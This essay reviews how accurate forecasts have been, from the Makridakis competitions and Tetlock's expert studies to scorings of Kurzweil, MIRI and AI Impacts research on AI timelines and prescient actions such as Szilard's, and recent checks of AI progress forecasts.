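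In the fifth competition, in 2020, entrants forecast sales at Walmart stores, and pure machine learning finally beat the simple methods and their combinations. Most of the leading entries relied on decision trees, with neural networks in a smaller role. The sales series were closely related, so a method could learn patterns from thousands of products that it couldn't learn from one. Naik was right that complicated methods would catch up, but they did so with a great deal of similar past data, which forecasters of unprecedented events don't have.

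### Experts on politics

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule of always predicting more of the same. Methods that used no knowledge of the subject were also hard to beat in the early Makridakis competitions.

The average combines Tetlock's two groups, which performed differently. The hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere, did clearly worse than random guessing and were more likely than the foxes to call something certain or impossible. The foxes beat guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule, though not by much. Naik's summary also says that hedgehogs used the word "moreover" in places where foxes used "however".

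Tetlock's results are much better evidence against hedgehogs than Sinick's case of Wiener, because they rest on thousands of forecasts by many people. They can't show that thinking like a fox causes accuracy, since Tetlock did not assign experts to a style of thinking. Naik saw some support for a causal link in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, where amateurs with internet access forecast world events well.

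For MIRI's purposes, how far ahead a forecast looks matters at least as much as its style. Tetlock wrote in his later book *Superforecasting* that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" (quoted in the programmer Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurists), and Sinick's cases all look at least ten years ahead.

### Forecasts of technology

The Tauri Group's 2012 report, by Carie Mullins, comes closest to MIRI's subject. It covers 2,092 past technology forecasts that were specific and complete enough to check. Because it leaves out vague forecasts, its results somewhat overstate the field's accuracy.

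Mullins compared eight forecasting methods with random guessing. Six did better by a statistically significant margin. The other two, "qualitative trend analysis" and "gaming and scenarios", also scored above chance, but the difference was small enough that it could have been luck. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded more often than forecasts from any other method, including expert opinion. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. Mullins also tried to build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed, but failed.

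According to Naik's summary, forecasts were "more likely to overestimate the event date", whereas an earlier study by the group had found optimists and pessimists in balance. Taken literally, this means that technology tended to arrive sooner than forecasters expected. But people also use "overestimate" loosely for expecting too much too soon, and the summary gives no example that would show which meaning is intended. Even if the literal reading is right, the result may be biased, because an event that hasn't happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast. If Mullins measured the error only for events that had occurred, the worst cases of premature optimism would be missing. The finding is too uncertain to justify moving an AI forecast earlier or later.

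### Scoring Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil was the technology forecaster LessWrong readers would have thought of first in 2014. He expects computing and most other technology to improve exponentially, and he had published long lists of dated predictions. Naik did not score these predictions in his review. In his posts on technology forecasting and on futures studies, he referred readers to an evaluation that others had done on LessWrong, and he noted that academics who study the future rarely seemed to cite Kurzweil.

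Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had organised that evaluation. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to judge them and nine did, each working through a list in random order and rating statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh used the same book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

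Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Thirty-four assessors rated 105 statements, and only about 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", a far worse result than for the ten-year predictions from the same book.

Holden Karnofsky and Luu drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer people who dismissed such arguments on the grounds that nobody can foresee the distant future. He rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He had also commissioned a scoring of predictions that three science-fiction writers had made in their non-fiction, mostly thirty or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert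 Heinlein 32%, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky thought that even an Asimov-like record on hard questions would be enough reason to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited as 86% accurate, and found that 4 of the 59 he could rate (7%) were correct. None of the other futurists he could score did better than 10%. He accused Karnofsky of rounding up, arguing that "weakly true" predictions are false as written and that near misses should count as wrong. If every ambiguous case and near miss counted as wrong, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%, all still far above Luu's futurists.

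His more technical complaint was that adding up all the ratings in the 2020 exercise was meaningless, because assessors had skipped statements as they pleased. He preferred to average the ratings for each prediction, which Armstrong had published separately in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. By that method, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true".

Luu is right that a share of ratings isn't a share of predictions. But his own measure, which rounds each prediction's average rating, is very strict. Each prediction got about 29 ratings, and if 25 people call it true and 4 call it false, the average is 1.55, which no longer rounds to "true". Counting a prediction as true when "true" was its most common rating gives 14 out of 105, or 13%, close to the 12% that Luu called nonsensical. Leaving out the nine assessors who skipped the most doesn't change either count. Kurzweil's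 score for 2019 ranges from about 3% to 24% depending on the measure, and he doesn't do well on any of them.

Luu and Karnofsky also asked different questions. Luu asked whether a reader could rely on a futurist's predictions as stated, and for Kurzweil's the answer is no. Karnofsky asked whether people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead, and for that purpose a prediction that comes true a few years late still has some value.

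Neither percentage means much unless we know how hard the predictions were. Two of the 172 statements came from a passage in which Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its main prediction was wrong. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants. A fair test would compare him with ordinary readers judging the same predictions in 1999. One commenter on Armstrong's post remembered making such judgments in the margins of the book as a high-school student, and promised to look for the copy.

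## Naik's advice on AI forecasting, and what MIRI and AI Impacts did

Naik finished his project in July 2014 with a post of advice for anyone who makes forecasts. It has twelve tips, and under several of them he added an assessment of how forecasters of AI were doing. In shortened form, the tips are:

1. Accept that forecasting is hard.
2. Don't reject a method because another field invented it.
3. Start with a few good general books, above all Silver's.
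4. Learn the main concepts and the guidelines that forecasting researchers have written.
5. Consider alternatives to forecasting, such as scenario analysis.
6. Look at forecasting in other fields, even ones that seem unrelated.
7. Start collecting data early.
8. Record forecasts together with the full reasoning behind them.
9. Check whether the experts on a subject are also good at forecasting it.
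10. Follow good practice in statistics, programming and economics, and begin with simple models.
11. Think about how open to be with data, code and internal debate.
12. Think about how a forecast may affect what people do.

Naik considered the last four less important and more tentative.

### Learning from other fields

As an example of successful borrowing, Naik cited Aaron Clauset and his co-authors, who had applied the power law for earthquakes to terrorist attacks. His "rough impression" was that AI forecasting was insular and made little use of such work. He had seen no clear justification for this insularity, only appeals to Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and to the idea that technology is fundamentally different from the physical world. He wanted at least some future studies to explain which lessons from other fields apply to AI, and why.

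The charge was partly unfair. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had already used psychological research on expertise to explain why AI forecasts should be poor. Experts do well at tasks that offer repetition and quick feedback, and forecasting the arrival of human-level AI offers neither. Naik granted that people around MIRI and LessWrong knew the work of Silver, Tetlock and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong better than most intellectuals did. His complaint applies better to readers who relied on Kurzweil and a few other computing futurists.

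Naik admitted that he had not read Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* and told his readers that they could get most of its value from an article.

### Scenarios, records and simple models

In scenario analysis, planners describe several possible futures and prepare for each, instead of estimating which is most likely. Naik thought this suited the main goals of AI forecasting better, because uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. If a group can't tell whether advanced AI is ten or fifty years away, planning for the average of thirty might suit neither case, so the group looks for steps that would help in both. However, nobody can score a scenario afterwards unless the planners gave it a probability.

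That makes the tip about recording forecasts more important. Someone trying in 2034 to work out what the evidence of 2014 implied would have to ignore everything that had happened since, which people find hard. Modellers who test a model on past data have the same problem, since they already know the outcomes. Naik concluded that only forecasts recorded in advance provide a convincing test.

Naik thought data collection was less urgent for AI than for other subjects, because plenty of people already documented hardware speed, and Katja Grace had reviewed progress in algorithms for MIRI in 2013. He also thought it was too early for detailed statistical work on AI. He advised forecasters to use simple models, ask experts to criticise them, and state the models' weaknesses. The Makridakis competitions gave him some evidence for simple models, but most of his other advice rests on his judgement.

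### MIRI's verdict on Sinick's project

In February 2014, before Naik began posting, MIRI published Muehlhauser's review of its strategic research in 2013, which included an assessment of Sinick's project. One of Muehlhauser's aims had been to test MIRI's assumptions, and he gave the summary of Sinick's findings as an example. He judged that it had made "only small steps" towards a good test.

Muehlhauser attributed this to the difficulty of the question. He wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important strategic question. Evidence that strong is twice as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false, so it would raise a 50% estimate of the claim's probability to 67%. If he was right, a few hours of reading per case could hardly have changed MIRI's course, whatever Sinick found.

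Time was also a factor, because an in-depth post, the category in which Muehlhauser put the summary, took 10 to 60 hours, while an expert interview took only a few hours of staff time. He planned to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014. He also wanted MIRI to explain what it already knew and describe open questions for others, rather than run large new studies itself. He made these plans two months before Naik's posts started, so they were not a judgment of Naik.

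### The Szilard case reopened

MIRI did pursue Sinick's question further, with a different researcher, Grace. In April 2014 she interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, as part of what she called MIRI's investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Her 72-page report on Leo Szilard followed in 2015.

Sinick had dismissed Szilard's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction because the danger seemed obvious. According to Wellerstein, it was far from obvious in 1934, because nobody had yet discovered fission. In the patent, Szilard essentially argued that if some nuclear process absorbed one neutron and released more than one, a chain reaction could follow. He didn't know what the process was, and he wanted to start his experiments with the wrong elements. Other physicists thought he was something of a crank, perhaps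 with reason. Even in 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi thought fears of a bomb were still too speculative.

In MIRI's summary, Sinick had said that he would have been more impressed by physicists who kept their work secret while only dimly aware of its destructive potential. Szilard's situation in 1934 was much closer to that than Sinick realised.

Sinick may also have misunderstood what the patent was for. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted to interest the British military, since security and technical officials would have to see a secret patent. In his view, Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. MIRI's *New report*, which announced Grace's study, does not settle what Szilard intended, but concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor won the military's attention.

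Szilard had more success in 1939, when he asked physicists not to publish on chain reactions. He persuaded scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a measurement of how many neutrons fission releases. Grace writes that this led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. She concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little, since the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to be why American work later sped up. Wellerstein credits a British report of 1941.

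This is the best-studied case of the kind Muehlhauser had asked for, and it moderately supports claim P. Szilard foresaw the technology eleven years before the first bomb and took targeted steps, most of which made little difference. His secrecy campaign also supports Sinick's doubts about concealing discoveries, because a single refusal ended it. But it led physicists to set up a system for screening publications, which grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

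When MIRI announced the report, it warned that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. It said it wanted to check a story people often told about Szilard, and did not mention Sinick. The two studies clearly belong to the same line of inquiry at MIRI, but that doesn't show that Grace built on Sinick's work.

### A search for prescient actions

Grace also co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about how AI may develop. For the group's *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for more people like Szilard. A *prescient action* is a specific effort to address a severe and complex problem decades ahead, made without wide concern among scientists, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether it is working.

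Korzekwa followed up 20 leads, spending about half an hour on each. He scored the cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. The number of years in advance had a weight of 20 out of 44, lack of feedback had 10, and the complexity of the prediction had 5. The novelty and severity of the threat, the specificity of the solution, and the lack of scientific concern made up the remaining 9.

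Korzekwa included Szilard and the Asilomar conference for comparison. Szilard scored 7.24, higher than any new case. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, with 7.11. The average was 5.6. Asilomar scored 5.70, and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99. Both had been on MIRI's 2013 list of cases that nobody had yet investigated. Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action among the new cases, though he thought six might qualify on closer study.

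The ranking means little, because more than half of the cases could have beaten Szilard within Korzekwa's own margins of error. His result on feedback is more robust. The cases averaged 3.8 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. Even the planners of Switzerland's mountain defences in the Second World War could learn from watching other countries fight. The cases' apparent shortfall on years in advance came from the weights. With equal weights, they scored best on that criterion.

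AI Impacts offered two explanations. Feedback may be common, and people working on AI risk will get more of it than they expect, or AI may be unusual, in which case past successes are weak evidence about it. Twenty half-hour reviews don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The survey has much in common with Sinick's project, including the ten-year minimum and the very short investigations. But AI Impacts credited its criteria to Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who had proposed them in 2015, and did not cite Sinick.

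### A dataset that did get used

The influence of Armstrong and Sotala's study on AI Impacts is much better documented than that of Sinick's or Naik's work. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong thanked Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for commissioning and paying for the study's data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year.

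The predictions often disagreed by fifty years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, contrary to an old joke that people predict AI for just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions.

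That last result was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Several people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Both authors agreed with her. The error does not affect the wide disagreement or the cluster at 16 to 25 years, since neither finding depends on that column.

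Grace found the error because she had been using the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. People may choose to work on AGI because they already think it is close, so their earlier date doesn't necessarily reflect better information.

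In 2016 Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, also found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from the predictions, because their collectors might have found quite different ones if they had known different people.

### Naik's tips and AI Impacts' practice

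AI Impacts did several things that Naik had recommended. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* reports that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in the areas covered. But these figures come from Grace's 2013 paper for MIRI, which Naik had cited in his tip on data, so that paper is an obvious common source for the page and his advice. AI Impacts had not updated the figures since 2013, so the page is also not an example of the continuing data collection he wanted.

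In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the project, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. It tested forecasting advice in ways Naik could not. For example, the organisers gave randomly chosen volunteers an hour's training in probability and common biases, which improved their forecasts for at least a year. Forecasters also did best when they reported comparing a question with similar past cases. The best 2% were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary volunteers were about events 100 days away.

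Naik would have agreed with much of this, including the use of comparison cases and the need to score forecasts. AI Impacts cited neither him nor Sinick on either page, and Kokotajlo plainly drew on Tetlock's research. He acknowledged the main limitation of that research, which was that its questions covered a few years ahead at most.

### Muehlhauser keeps looking

At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser kept studying the question he had given Sinick. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) examined 100 predictions from a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written, ambiguously, that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions. But they called a second list of 25 less likely and described those as "even money bets, give or take a factor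 of five", meaning chances between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the first 100 were more than 83% likely, which was badly overconfident.

Muehlhauser learned the same lesson from the history of AI forecasts that Sinick had learned from *The Limits to Growth*. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. People still cite the quote as an example of early hype, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser also read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, which impressed him, and found that many writers had misrepresented it.

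In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) then looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast gave 1972 to 1988 as the period for "reliable weather forecasts" without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Usually nobody had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary reader would have predicted, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasts had been difficult to get right.

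He commissioned a follow-up to the technology study Naik had reviewed, from the same researchers, and found its results hard to learn from too. He was not convinced by their comparison with random guessing, which weakens the finding that most forecasting methods beat chance.

Muehlhauser also found details in Tetlock's book that a reader could miss by following Naik's advice to skip it. Experts' accuracy does decline towards chance over five years, but when Muehlhauser checked the figures, the drop was smaller than he had assumed. The "long-term" forecasts were mostly for three to five years ahead, so they provide little evidence about forecasts over the decades that concerned MIRI. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

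### Forecasting AI now

MIRI's leaders no longer try to say when advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain why in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish easy calls, such as predicting that a technology will arrive, from hard calls, such as predicting when. They give the example of Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They think people should act without waiting for a date.

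They also point to how much forecasts have moved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate of when the first general AI would arrive was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Forecasters who reacted slowly to evidence would produce large revisions in the same direction like these, but two are too few to prove inefficiency.

AI Impacts still asks for dates. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) describes its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 survey had not been published as of October 2025. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 respondents did. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Still, Grace has kept the questions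 almost identical across surveys, so she can track how opinion changes and others can score the answers.

Kokotajlo now publishes his own forecasts. Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in April that he and his colleagues were mainly working on their next big scenario and tentatively planned to update their AI timelines every quarter. Naik had recommended both writing scenarios and recording forecasts, but Tetlock's work, which Kokotajlo had studied closely for AI Impacts, is a more likely influence.

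Some of these forecasts can now be checked, and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it took nine. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

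Tournament forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, about AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks that the institute scored that year, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The specialists were closer on all four, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped more than a good general forecasting record. However, the four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.
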